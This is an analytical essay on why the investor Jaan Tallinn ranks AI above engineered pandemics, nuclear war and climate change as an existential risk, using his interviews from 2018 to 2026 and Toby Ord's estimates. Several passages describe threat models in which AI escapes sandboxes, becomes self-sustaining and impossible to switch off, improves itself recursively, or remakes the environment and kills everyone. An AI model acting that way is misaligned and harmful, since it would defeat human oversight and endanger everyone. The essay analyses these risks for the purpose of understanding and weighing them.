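# Jaan Tallinn on why AI ranks above other existential risks

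## Tallinn's ranking and how he has stated it

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer, investor and philanthropist who ranks artificial intelligence above nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change as a threat to humanity's survival. He grew up in the Soviet Union, ran a computer games company and became a founding engineer of the file-sharing service Kazaa and then of Skype. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and he invested early in two leading AI companies, DeepMind and Anthropic. According to *Jaan Tallinn*, a short biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he also sits on the Board of Sponsors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project.

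Tallinn nonetheless started with AI. Around 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype, he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine able to improve itself could escape human control. Tallinn told Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that he wrote software to put the roughly one thousand essays in chronological order and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He then emailed Yudkowsky, met him in 2009 and came away convinced that he had to do something about the problem.

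### Existential and catastrophic risks

Tallinn's ranking depends on how he defines existential risk. He told Thought Economics, an interview website, that existential risks are those that could end the human species or permanently limit civilisation's long-term potential. The second half of the definition includes futures where people survive but can never recover what they lost. A global catastrophic risk, by contrast, could cause enormous worldwide harm, but humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, and it would become existential only if it led to something from which humanity could not recover.

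Tallinn credits other people with the reason for separating risks that could kill everyone from those that could kill most people. He told Thought Economics that the astronomer Martin Rees had remarked that the difference between killing 90% of humanity and killing 100% is not 10%, because killing everyone also kills all future generations. He made the same point, using 99% instead of 90%, in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). He guessed that the idea came from Bertrand Russell, but the host, Lucas Perry, corrected him, saying it came from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

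In a world of eight billion people, the last 1% is 80 million lives. If only those alive now count, losing that 1% would be terrible but a much smaller loss than the deaths of the other 99%. Tallinn also counts everyone who might have lived afterwards, which makes losing the last 1% by far the greater loss. He therefore ranks dangers by how likely they are to cause human extinction, and a war that killed billions could rank low. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive could accept all of his factual beliefs and still rank the dangers differently.

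Some existential risks do not worry Tallinn much. Asked in Technologist's *Life after Skype* what existential risks are, he began with the chance that a hydrogen bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and with asteroids. He said that an asteroid that might be big enough to sterilise the planet arrives every 10 million to 100 million years. That is between one chance in a million and one in 100,000 per century, far lower than the figures he quotes for dangers that people create.

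### The order he gave in 2021

Tallinn set out his ranking most fully in his April 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Perry asked how he compared AI with synthetic biology, climate change and nuclear weapons, and Tallinn gave two answers in quick succession.

Tallinn first compared risks using the three criteria that the effective altruism movement uses to choose causes, which are importance, tractability (how much extra effort would help) and neglectedness. By those criteria, he said, AI risk was "much higher than any other risk". He then ranked the dangers "in terms of just existential risks", leaving tractability and neglectedness aside. He put AI first, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet identified, third. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of new organisms or parts of organisms, and the main fear is that it could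 be used to engineer pandemics.

The third entry is a placeholder. Tallinn reasoned that AI risk and synthetic biology risk are both less than a hundred years old as concepts, so another contender could well emerge in the next hundred. He had in mind both new technologies and changes in how people understand their situation, such as finding reason to think the world is a simulation.

Perry pointed out that nuclear war and climate change were both missing from the list. Tallinn called them huge catastrophic risks that he did not want to dismiss, but thought either one less likely to kill everyone than AI or synthetic biology. He deferred to the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* on nuclear war, recalling that Ord put the existential risk at around 1% or less. He also deferred to experts on biology, saying that he knew far less about it than about computers. He ranked AI first after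 long study of his own, but relied a good deal on other people's judgement in ranking the risks below it.

### Statements before and after

Tallinn's comparison seemed closer three years earlier, at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. The moderator, Nathan Labenz, asked whether any other existential risk came near AI in urgency. Tallinn said that synthetic biology had "always been in a very close race with AI", since it is cheaper and easier to use for destruction. He put AI ahead because people can use intelligence to control synthetic biology, but may not be able to control AI that way. His 2018 answer is hard to reconcile with his 2021 phrase, "much higher than any other risk", if both compare the risks in the same way. They may not, since Labenz asked about urgency and the 2021 phrase belongs to the three-part test.

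Tallinn gave an earlier explanation of his priorities in *Existential Risk*, a piece for the online magazine Edge. He called himself a convinced consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, and argued for working where one's marginal impact is highest. He wrote that inequality and global warming were "clearly very important issues" but that he could not make a significant difference to them. This explanation concerns what one programmer with money and a reputation in software can do, and does not mention the relative size of the risks.

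Palladium's 2019 interview with Tallinn, *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, is about AI and mentions other catastrophes only in an aside. Tallinn gave his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, on the condition that no other catastrophe came first. He thought that if AGI never arrived, the main reason would probably be that humanity had "screw[ed] up in some other way", but he did not say how.

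Tallinn already had his top three when CNBC interviewed him during the coronavirus pandemic. *These are the 3 existential threats for humanity*, an account of that interview on the Greek news site Protothema, lists them as AI, synthetic biology and "known unknowns". The last phrase looks like a slip for "unknown unknowns", since the article explains it as "things we may not be able to think about at the moment". Citing Ord, Tallinn put the chance that humanity would not survive the century at one in six. He also said that climate change would not be an existential threat unless some unpredictable scenario came true. In April 2021 he was less categorical, calling climate change "very plausibly an existential risk", but not within the next 10 or even 50 years. He kept it outside the top three both times, first because he thought it unlikely to be an existential threat and later because he thought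 any such threat was decades away.

Since then his interviews have mostly been about AI. Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn* (2024) was recorded a year after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In it, he and Hsu discussed the speed of progress and how a system might break out of a data centre, and Tallinn called experiments at the frontier "completely reckless".

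He returned to Manifold in April 2026 and again gave no ranking, but he agreed with Hsu that humanity faces a very difficult challenge and called it "the biggest challenge that we've ever faced". Nuclear weapons came up as an encouraging precedent, a case where people had made a serious effort to stop a dangerous technology from spreading. He also compared some of the harms AI might do. He said that job losses are a real problem, but that people who mainly fear extinction should say so rather than campaign on jobs in the hope of a useful side effect. Futures of vast suffering, which some researchers consider worse than extinction, worry him "not a lot", partly because they seem a narrow target to hit.

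Tallinn's BBC interview of December 2026 is also about AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. He wants governments to pause the training of new models while existing ones stay in use, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). Statements from every period of his public life thus support ranking AI first, but the order of the risks below it is based on what he said between 2018 and 2021.

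Tallinn's position is stronger than the best-known public statement on the subject. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence, signed by many prominent AI researchers and executives, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. That wording puts AI on a par with the other two risks. Someone who thought nuclear war was the greater danger could sign it in good conscience but could not accept Tallinn's ranking.

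### Three claims in one ranking

"AI comes first" can mean that AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, that it is the most urgent danger, or that the next dollar does the most good there. Tallinn believes all three, and he shifts between them in interviews. One can be true without the others. For example, the most likely cause of extinction might be a century away, and an urgent danger might already have more money than anyone can usefully spend.

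Tallinn's top three of 2021 rests on the claim about likelihood. He has been reluctant to put a number on it because he fears a self-fulfilling prophecy. He came closest on Manifold in 2026, when he imagined a world in which he gave up working on AI risk and spent his time dancing: "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". This was an offhand figure for an imaginary case, and it covers only AI. A comparison also requires probabilities for the other risks, which he has taken mainly from Ord.

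Urgency is a less clear-cut reason for ranking AI first. It supports placing AI above climate change, since Tallinn puts any existential danger from warming more than 50 years away. But he told the Future of Life Institute that synthetic biology was "happening as we speak" and in some sense even faster than AI, and he gave this as one of his two reasons for placing it second. Based on that statement, synthetic biology might have ranked first on speed alone.

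The claim about the next dollar needs the most evidence, because it depends on what money can achieve and on what other funders already do. Tallinn's main support for it is that AI done right would make the other risks easier to manage. But he also told Manifold in 2026 that much technical safety research has ended up making AI more capable, and he is far surer that work in the field will have an effect than that the effect will be good. If some of the money speeds up the danger it is meant to reduce, AI could be the largest risk and still not the best place for a donation. The Edge argument is also limited, since it may well show that Tallinn should work on AI, but a virologist who reasoned the same way could end up in pandemic prevention.

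### From decades to years

The date is the part of Tallinn's view that has changed most. His statements do not all refer to the same thing, so the table lists what each one describes.

| When and where | What Tallinn said | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, San Francisco | Progress on safety is "against an unknown deadline" | No date |
| 2019, Palladium | Median in the 2040s, with more than a 1% chance within ten years | Arrival of AGI, if no other disaster comes first |
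| April 2021, Future of Life Institute | "in the next 10 or 50 years" | Period in which AI is an existential risk |
| May 2024, Manifold | Years away rather than decades (Hsu's summary of what both men thought) | Arrival of AGI |
| April 2026, Manifold | "probably years, not decades" | His AI timelines in general |
| December 2026, BBC, in Dina | "extinction in the next few years" | Extinction, if people do not keep AI under control |

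Tallinn's timeline shortened most clearly between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 his median was in the 2040s, at least twenty years away, and by 2024 he was thinking in single years. His timeline has also shortened since 2021, but by less than it first appears. In April 2021 he gave a range of 10 to 50 years, which put the short end at 2031. "The next few years", which he said in December 2026, falls near that short end, but he no longer includes the 50-year end.

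In the spring of 2026, he was unsure of the newer dates. He told Manifold that his timelines were "highly uncertain" and that he was not 90% sure of any of his claims about them. He mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress whose production he had supported. The BBC warning, which sounds firmer, describes what he expects if governments do nothing.

The shorter time frame strengthens his case for ranking AI above climate change, because that case was already about timing. It does less to support ranking AI above synthetic biology, which he regarded in 2021 as a present danger.

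## Why he puts AI first

Tallinn gives four reasons for putting AI first: it ranks first on the effective altruist test for choosing causes, it could kill everyone, little time is left to prevent that, and solving the AI problem would make the other risks easier to deal with.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists in effect multiply the three scores in their test, so even a huge problem is a poor choice if money can do nothing about it. Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that AI came out far ahead, but he did not score it on each criterion. He considers AI important because of the danger of extinction, and his other interviews suggest how he sees the other two criteria.

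Tallinn's clearest figures are on neglectedness. When Hsu asked him on Manifold in April 2026 about spending on AI, he put it at roughly $1 trillion a year, including data centres and energy. He thought safety research received $1 billion at most, though he said it was hard to decide what counts. By these estimates, spending on AI is at least 1,000 times spending on safety research. This does not show that AI risk is more neglected than pandemic risk, because that comparison also depends on how much people spend on preventing pandemics.

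Rich donors were also slow to take an interest. In Manifold's *Coronavirus, Existential Risk, and AI* (2020), the first of his three interviews with Hsu, Tallinn said that he had talked to about a thousand billionaires with very little result. Elon Musk and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz did take up the cause, but independently of him.

On tractability, Tallinn told Palladium in 2019 that neglect was itself a reason for hope. Few people had worked on alignment, which means making AI pursue what people want, because the world offered no incentive to do so, and easy gains probably remained. His experience since then has been less encouraging. He told Manifold in 2026 that efforts to shape regulation had not gone far with the current US administration, and that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race. He now puts more hope in public pressure, and he cites human cloning as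 a technology that companies could have profited from but did not pursue. Under this test, tractability is the weakest part of his case, which depends mostly on how large and how neglected he thinks the danger is.

### How AI could kill everyone

Tallinn describes the adoption of AI as delegation. In 2020 he told Manifold that a chief executive who wants to get more done has to hand decisions to other people, and gives up some control each time. Humanity is doing the same with machines. In 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that AI, unlike a new employee, keeps getting more competent while people stay at much the same level. It is also not human, so nobody can count on it to share human concerns.

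Competition makes it harder to resist handing decisions to AI, because a company or army that leaves them to slower humans may lose to one that does not. Tallinn therefore thinks some organisations could eventually run with no people in them. Companies already harm outsiders in pursuit of profit, but people still make the main decisions, which limits the damage. A fully automated organisation would lack that check and could act too fast for anyone to follow. These concerns do not depend on AGI, or even on AI that pursues its own goals. Tallinn extends them to systems that only answer questions, because these still have to select sources and put one result first.

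In 2020 he said that people must keep control over both AI development and the environment. Without control over AI development, they could hardly predict what the most capable systems would do. Control over the environment matters because people can live only within a narrow range of conditions. A change of 100 degrees would be tiny by astronomical standards, he said in 2021, but would kill everyone. Machines can work in space and in radioactive areas. Tallinn thought that an AI might remove the atmosphere, because most engineering is probably easier in a vacuum. In 2026 he described a slower route, in which the economy turns to serving AI, data centres outbid farms for land, and people starve. He does not put much weight on any one scenario, because each added detail makes it less likely.

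Tallinn accepts the common objection that people can switch AI off, but only while it cannot build and maintain its own infrastructure. He worries about AI that can, which he calls self-sustaining AI, and compares it to the coronavirus, which is still spreading despite efforts to stop it. His argument that AI could cause extinction depends on it reaching that point. Through delegation alone, people could lose control of markets or armies but survive and be able to regain some of it. To kill everyone, an AI would also have to be unstoppable and indifferent to the conditions people need to live. Tallinn points out that existing systems have escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. That is some evidence that AI can be hard to contain, but he acknowledges that no system can yet support itself.

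Tallinn has also suggested how he could be wrong about extinction. In 2020, Hsu asked him for the strongest argument against worrying about AI. One of his two answers, which he called "really crazy", was that an AI might have to give up very little to keep humans around, because almost all the resources in the universe are beyond Earth. An AI that expected to meet other powerful agents might also conclude that it would benefit from being nice to weaker ones when this took few resources. But he said that by default it would use as much of the Earth as it could to reach everything else. Even if it spared people, a future in which they never regained control could still be an existential catastrophe under his definition.

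In 2021 Tallinn added to his comparison of AI with synthetic biology, arguing that people would keep some advantage over a pathogen because, unlike an AI, it has no strategy.

### How much time is left

In 2019 Tallinn told Palladium that humanity's remaining time might be better measured in clock cycles, the basic steps of a computer processor, than in years. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments and search by brute force for a design that works, much as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. If reaching dangerous AI takes a certain amount of computation, every new data centre brings the date closer. Tallinn recalled a DeepMind researcher who had given up his earlier view that AGI was at least 300 years away. The researcher had held that view because he typically had to wait a week for the results of an experiment.

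Suppose, for illustration, that the computation still required would take today's machines 100 years. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, machines would finish it in under seven. Better algorithms would shorten the time further by reducing the computation required, so even a count of clock cycles gives no fixed deadline.

There might also be more time than this suggests if AI still lacks something fundamental. Tallinn said in 2021 that diminishing returns from extra computing power would have been a sign of this, but developers he knew had told him they saw none. In April 2026 he was still uncertain but said he would bet that the transformer, the design behind current language models, is enough.

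By then he was also stressing that AI helps to build AI. He told Manifold that coding agents write software for training the next generation of models, and that AI helps design the chips those models run on. A process that speeds itself up in this way grows exponentially, like an epidemic in which each infection causes more. Companies in a race have a strong incentive to strengthen the effect. He suggested imagining an AI company that replaces its staff and finally its chief executive with AI, and then keeps developing AI as before.

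In his BBC interview of December 2026, he said of this feedback, "That process needs to stop", as Dina reports. He wants a temporary pause from governments to give them and researchers time to develop stronger safeguards and study the risks of more advanced systems, according to The Express Tribune. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) gives his reason as the danger that models could begin improving themselves without human intervention. This danger, known as recursive self-improvement, is what first drew him to Yudkowsky's essays.

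Tallinn also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, calling it a step in the right direction. But blocking a release does little about the feedback that alarms him, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. A moratorium on training would address it more directly, provided that it covered every stage. Dina also reports a warning from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that capping how well a raw model may predict text would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches skills such as coding. A moratorium that covered only the first stage would have the same weakness.

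Some critics see stark warnings from the industry as product hype, or calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. It is fair to ask about Tallinn's interests, since he led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). Hype would not easily explain a demand to stop making the product. The second charge is stronger, because a freeze that left existing models in use could help the leading companies, but neither charge affects whether the feedback is dangerous.

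### The leverage argument

Tallinn's last reason is that making AI safe would give people powerful help in dealing with pandemics and much else, while eliminating the danger from engineered pandemics would still leave them with AI to deal with. He told Manifold in 2020 that this was one of the reasons he worked on AI safety rather than biosafety. In 2021 he called AI "the only meta technology", meaning that it alone could be used to fix the others.

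A worked example shows how much this adds. It is an illustration and not Tallinn's own sum. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He has since reassessed the risks, but these are the figures that were in print when Tallinn gave his 2021 ranking. If the four risks are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

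9/10 × 29/30 × 999/1,000 × 999/1,000 ≈ 86.8%.

The table shows how removing one of the risks changes the result. The last row also includes safe AI's effect on the other three risks, on the arbitrary assumption that it would halve them.

| What people achieve | Chance of avoiding all four | Gain in percentage points, before rounding the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.8% | 0 |
| Remove pandemic risk | 89.8% | 3.0 |
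| Remove AI risk | 96.5% | 9.6 |
| Remove AI risk and halve the others | 98.2% | 11.4 |

Most of AI's advantage in the example comes from Ord's high estimate of AI risk. Leverage adds only 1.8 points, and even if safe AI eliminated the other three risks, the total gain would be 13.2 points.

Leverage matters more to someone who thinks AI is less dangerous. Without it, removing AI risk beats removing pandemic risk only if AI risk is above 1 in 30, but with it the threshold falls to about 1 in 64. Even with leverage, AI doesn't always rank first. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which is enough to swap the figures for AI and pandemics. If they were swapped, removing pandemic risk would gain 9.6 points, while removing AI risk and halving the others would gain 8.1.

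### Objections to the leverage argument

The extra help comes only if people build advanced AI and align it. A moratorium on training removes the risk from new models while it lasts, but it also gives up any help they might have given. In the example, a moratorium that held for the whole century would gain at most 9.6 points instead of 11.4. Tallinn's 2021 argument therefore does not fully support what he asked for in 2026.

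His partial answer is that existing models would stay in use. In April 2026 he told Manifold that a good future might be one in which people slowed down a lot and adopted the AI tools they already had. He also wants the halt to be temporary, so further help from AI would come later. Ord puts the combined risk from pandemics, nuclear war and climate change at about 3.5% over the century, which is roughly 0.36% per decade if the risk is the same every year. If safe AI would halve that, a ten-year delay would add about 0.18 percentage points of risk. A pause would then be worthwhile, for survival alone, if it cut AI risk from 10% to less than about 9.8%.

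The usefulness of safe AI can also be an argument for pressing ahead. Tallinn raised it in 2020 as the more reasonable of his two arguments against worrying. He said AI might solve so many problems that an expected-value calculation could favour risking everyone's death. He did not believe this, but he would not put its probability at zero. Ord's figures count against it, since accepting a 10% risk from AI to remove a 3.5% risk from the other three would make survival less likely. The case would have to depend on other benefits, such as cures for diseases, and these would have to outweigh the loss of all future generations, which Tallinn regards as by far the worst part of extinction.

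"Getting AI right" also has to mean more than building AI that does what its user wants. An obedient system could help someone design a pathogen, so solving alignment only in this narrow sense could increase the danger from synthetic biology. The leverage argument works only if people also control who can use such systems and for what.

Another disaster could also come first. Tallinn did not address this possibility when he made the leverage argument in 2020 and 2021, but some of his other remarks are relevant. He called the coronavirus pandemic a "minimum viable global catastrophe" and hoped it would make people more willing to cooperate. In 2026 he welcomed the news that war in Iran was delaying data centre construction in the Middle East. He evidently thinks some disasters can make people more cautious or give them more time. His short timeline also supports his argument, since on Ord's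 figures the other three risks total only about 0.2% over five years.

But those figures cover only existential catastrophes, and a much smaller disaster could ruin the chances of managing AI. Tallinn says slowing AI down will take international coordination, including with China. A war between China and the United States could make such coordination impossible for years, even if nearly everyone survived.

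## Why he ranks nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics lower, and who disagrees

Tallinn ranks nuclear war and climate change below AI mainly because he thinks some people would survive them, at least for the next few decades. He thinks an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, but he ranks it second to AI because people would have a better chance of fighting a pathogen than an AI.

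### Nuclear war

Tallinn considers nuclear weapons the first existential risk humanity faced, but thinks they posed that risk for only about a decade. He told the Future of Life Institute that between the mid-1930s and the mid-1940s nobody knew whether the planet would survive the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists feared that a bomb's heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to fuse more of them until the whole atmosphere had burned. Tallinn described LA-602, the Manhattan Project's report on the question, as the first research on existential risk.

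In their paper, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to a pocket of heated air with the energy it would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that every sufficiently violent collision between nitrogen nuclei leads to fusion, and the losses were still larger. Tallinn remembered a threefold safety margin. In fact the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at worst, but reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb far bigger than any then planned. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their estimate that such a bomb would exceed 1,000 cubic metres, and their finding that a further loss of energy would stop the reaction even then.

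"Nobody knew" is a slight overstatement. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he quickly convinced Teller and Robert Oppenheimer in 1942 that ignition would not happen. He "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, and it concedes that air might burn in some more complicated way. The physicist Adrian Kent still judges, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, that it "fairly definitively refuted" the danger. Tallinn added that weapons scientists got a later calculation of thermonuclear yield wrong. He probably meant the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers predicted.

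Tallinn says humanity has been lucky with the laws of physics in two ways, since nuclear weapons are hard to build and no single one can destroy the planet. He regards nuclear winter as the main danger that remains. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, cooling would begin within weeks, affect both hemispheres and peak two to three years after the war. The review adds that researchers at Los Alamos dispute how severe the cooling would be.

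Tallinn thought it very plausible that between a thousand and a few million people would survive a nuclear winter, and that this would be enough to rebuild civilisation. His range is much gloomier than the published estimates. *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a blog post, cites estimates of one to five billion deaths, which would leave at least three billion of the world's eight billion people alive. Humanity could therefore avoid extinction even if those estimates are much too low. His claim about recovery is less secure, because he gave no argument that a thousand people, perhaps scattered and short of food, could rebuild civilisation. If they survived but never recovered, the war would still be an existential catastrophe by his own definition.

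The science is also less settled than his phrase "as far as people have calculated" suggests. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article about the division among scientists, Ross (2025) explains that Congress ordered a review in 2021 covering scenarios from small regional exchanges to war between major powers. The National Academies published that review as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee concluded that uncertainties build up at every step, from the weapons used to the effects on society, and that nobody can yet give precise outcomes for any scenario. The assessment did not cover radioactive fallout. The committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That advice is sensible for planning,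 but Tallinn's ranking depends on the extreme cases.

He set aside what he called "weird secondary effects" because they are hard to model confidently. A war could also destroy trade and government, start further wars or lead desperate states to use biological weapons. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that a model cannot show how likely something is if it leaves that thing out. The post is about climate, but its argument is a good reply here too. If collapse is the most likely route from nuclear war to permanent ruin, a calculation of soot and crop yields will miss it. The post adds that leaving collapse out of a model is no reason to think the risk of it is very high.

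Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an all-out nuclear war this century is 20%. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe from nuclear war implies that only one such war in 200 would cause one. If indirect effects raised that share to one in ten, the total risk would be 2%, or twenty times Ord's figure. That is still below his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Nuclear war would match his 1 in 10 for AI only if half of all such wars caused an existential catastrophe. Indirect effects could therefore make nuclear war a much bigger existential risk than Tallinn allows without changing his ranking, unless AI is also much less dangerous than Ord thinks.

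### Climate change

Tallinn told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change would be an existential risk only in "a runaway scenario", where warming causes further warming until it is out of control, as probably happened on Venus. In April 2021, when Perry had just asked him about runaway warming in which dying ocean plankton might disrupt the atmosphere, he said climate change was "very plausibly" existential, though not within 50 years. He may have meant both times that only runaway warming could be existential, and added in 2021 that it would take a long time. But by saying "very plausibly", he gave the possibility more weight than he had a few months earlier.

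The philosopher Émile Torres, a former visiting scholar at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, attacked the CNBC remark in the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Torres mentions the suspicion that a man worth an estimated $900 million might play down threats that will probably not harm him, but thinks the deeper cause is longtermism, the view that the very distant future matters most. On this view, heatwaves, famines and mass migration hardly count, because this century's deaths are few compared with trillions of future lives. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

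Torres agrees with Tallinn on the main factual point, that runaway climate change is unlikely but not impossible. But Torres thinks climate change should be a top priority whether or not it could end humanity, and that it is a mistake to rank it low because people would survive. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses a ranking of extinction risks as a general guide to what matters. It is weaker against Tallinn's argument from timing, because even someone who cared only about people alive today would have reason to deal first with something that might kill them all within a few years.

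Torres's use of Bostrom has also drawn criticism. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should all be to reduce existential risk, but omits his opening words, "For standard utilitarians". A reply to Torres on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cites a scientific consensus that climate change will not cause human extinction or turn Earth into Venus. It accepts that climate change may cause wars, refugee crises and the loss of whole ecosystems. It also concedes that critics can be sincere when they accuse effective altruists of neglecting climate change by asking so often whether it is an existential risk.

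A more scientific challenge came from Tallinn's own circle. Luke Kemp, then a researcher at the Cambridge centre, was the lead author of "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper in the journal PNAS. Kemp and his co-authors argued that scientists had studied the worst outcomes of warming far too little, including how famine, conflict and political breakdown could make one another worse. They said nobody had done enough work to dismiss extinction, though they did not claim it was likely. That gap in the research makes it hard to be confident that climate change belongs outside the top three.

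The best reply is that extreme warming now looks less likely. Ord reviewed his four main estimates about four years after *The Precipice* came out. He divides the climate problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes and how much damage the warming does. Many of the direst predictions assume the highest of four standard emissions pathways, but the world is now heading for somewhere between the lowest two. Scientists also know more about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It would be about 1.2°C without feedbacks, but effects such as extra water vapour increase it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and gives a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C.

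The panel now expects several kinds of serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, which offsets some of the improvement in the warming estimates. Those estimates are also little help in judging the risk of Kemp's chains of famine and conflict, which might start without extreme temperatures. If hotter decades made nuclear war more likely, a ranking would count some of the danger from climate change under nuclear war.

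### Engineered pandemics

Tallinn put synthetic biology second, after AI, because the work was moving quickly and he had heard no strong argument that "species-ending replicators" were impossible. He reasoned that evolution has produced terrible diseases only by accident, since it cannot plan ahead or set out to destroy a species. He told the Future of Life Institute that people, who can do both, are "more powerful optimizers" than evolution and could deliberately build something far more dangerous than anything in nature.

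He applies a stricter test to engineered pandemics than to nuclear war, where he relies on calculations that some people would survive. For pandemics, he treats the lack of a proof of safety as a reason to worry. This is partly reasonable, because a pathogen copies itself, while the world has a fixed number of warheads and each can destroy only a limited area. But human extinction from a pandemic could still be very unlikely even if nobody has shown that it is impossible. To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote islands and people in isolation, and keep spreading after governments had noticed it.

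Defences against pandemics have improved in some ways since 2020. The mumps vaccine, the fastest developed before the coronavirus pandemic, took about four years, but scientists produced several coronavirus vaccines within a year. Ord is also hopeful about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal an unknown virus, and about cleaner indoor air, which works against diseases nobody has identified yet. But Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and some laboratories still make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly to study them.

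Tallinn ranks pandemics below AI because a pathogen has no strategy. That helps people contend with a pathogen after a laboratory accident, but it helps less after a deliberate attack, because the attackers can plan, release more than one pathogen and adapt to the response.

People who engineer pathogens may also have AI to help them. Perry asked Tallinn in 2021 how AI might speed up this work, but Tallinn answered with his comparison between people and evolution and did not address the part about AI. Ord thinks language models could increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophic pandemic. Few people want to do this, but the more who can, the greater the chance that one of them will.

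AI companies began to take this possibility seriously in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give people meaningful help with biological and other weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Evidence from practical work was weaker. That summer, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. The results, published in 2026, showed no significant difference in how many finished the whole series, although the language-model group did slightly better on most individual tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

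If AI does help people make pathogens, the top two risks on Tallinn's list overlap. They can still be ranked separately by who is in control. A pandemic that people start with an AI's help counts under synthetic biology, while one that an AI starts for its own ends counts under AI. This keeps the probabilities separate but is less useful for deciding what to do, because better vaccines and cleaner air would protect people in both cases. Work on pandemics would therefore also remove one of the ways an AI could kill everyone, which the leverage argument leaves out.

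The overlap also affects which AI systems count as safe. Tallinn said in 2021 that it would be safer to hand decisions to an AI that knew nothing about people and only made predictions about subjects such as chemistry or microbiology. Such a system would be poor at manipulating people or plotting against them, but it could be among the most dangerous if used by someone who wanted to design a pathogen.

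### Other people's estimates

When Ord reviewed the four risks, he said none had moved far from his original figures, most of which he had rounded to the nearest factor of ten. He did not publish new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, while the war in Ukraine, a likely new arms race and the loss of a foundation that had provided about 45% of the money for work on reducing nuclear arms had raised the risk from nuclear war. He found the changes in pandemic and AI risk mixed. AI companies were racing harder, but governments had begun to pay attention, and language models were not agents pursuing goals of their own. That last point is less reassuring now that companies have built agents from language models, as Ord expected.

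Ord ranks the risks in the same order as Tallinn, but this is weak confirmation because Tallinn took much of the lower part of his ranking from Ord. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more independent check. Its participants were 89 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting short-term events, and 80 specialists, 32 of them in AI and the rest in other existential risks. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) gives their median estimates for AI and nuclear war, along with July 2023 figures from the forecasting website Metaculus on what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. The figures for engineered pathogens come from the tournament's own report.

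| Risk | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Specialists in each risk, extinction by 2100 | Metaculus, cause of any global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 41% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 27% |
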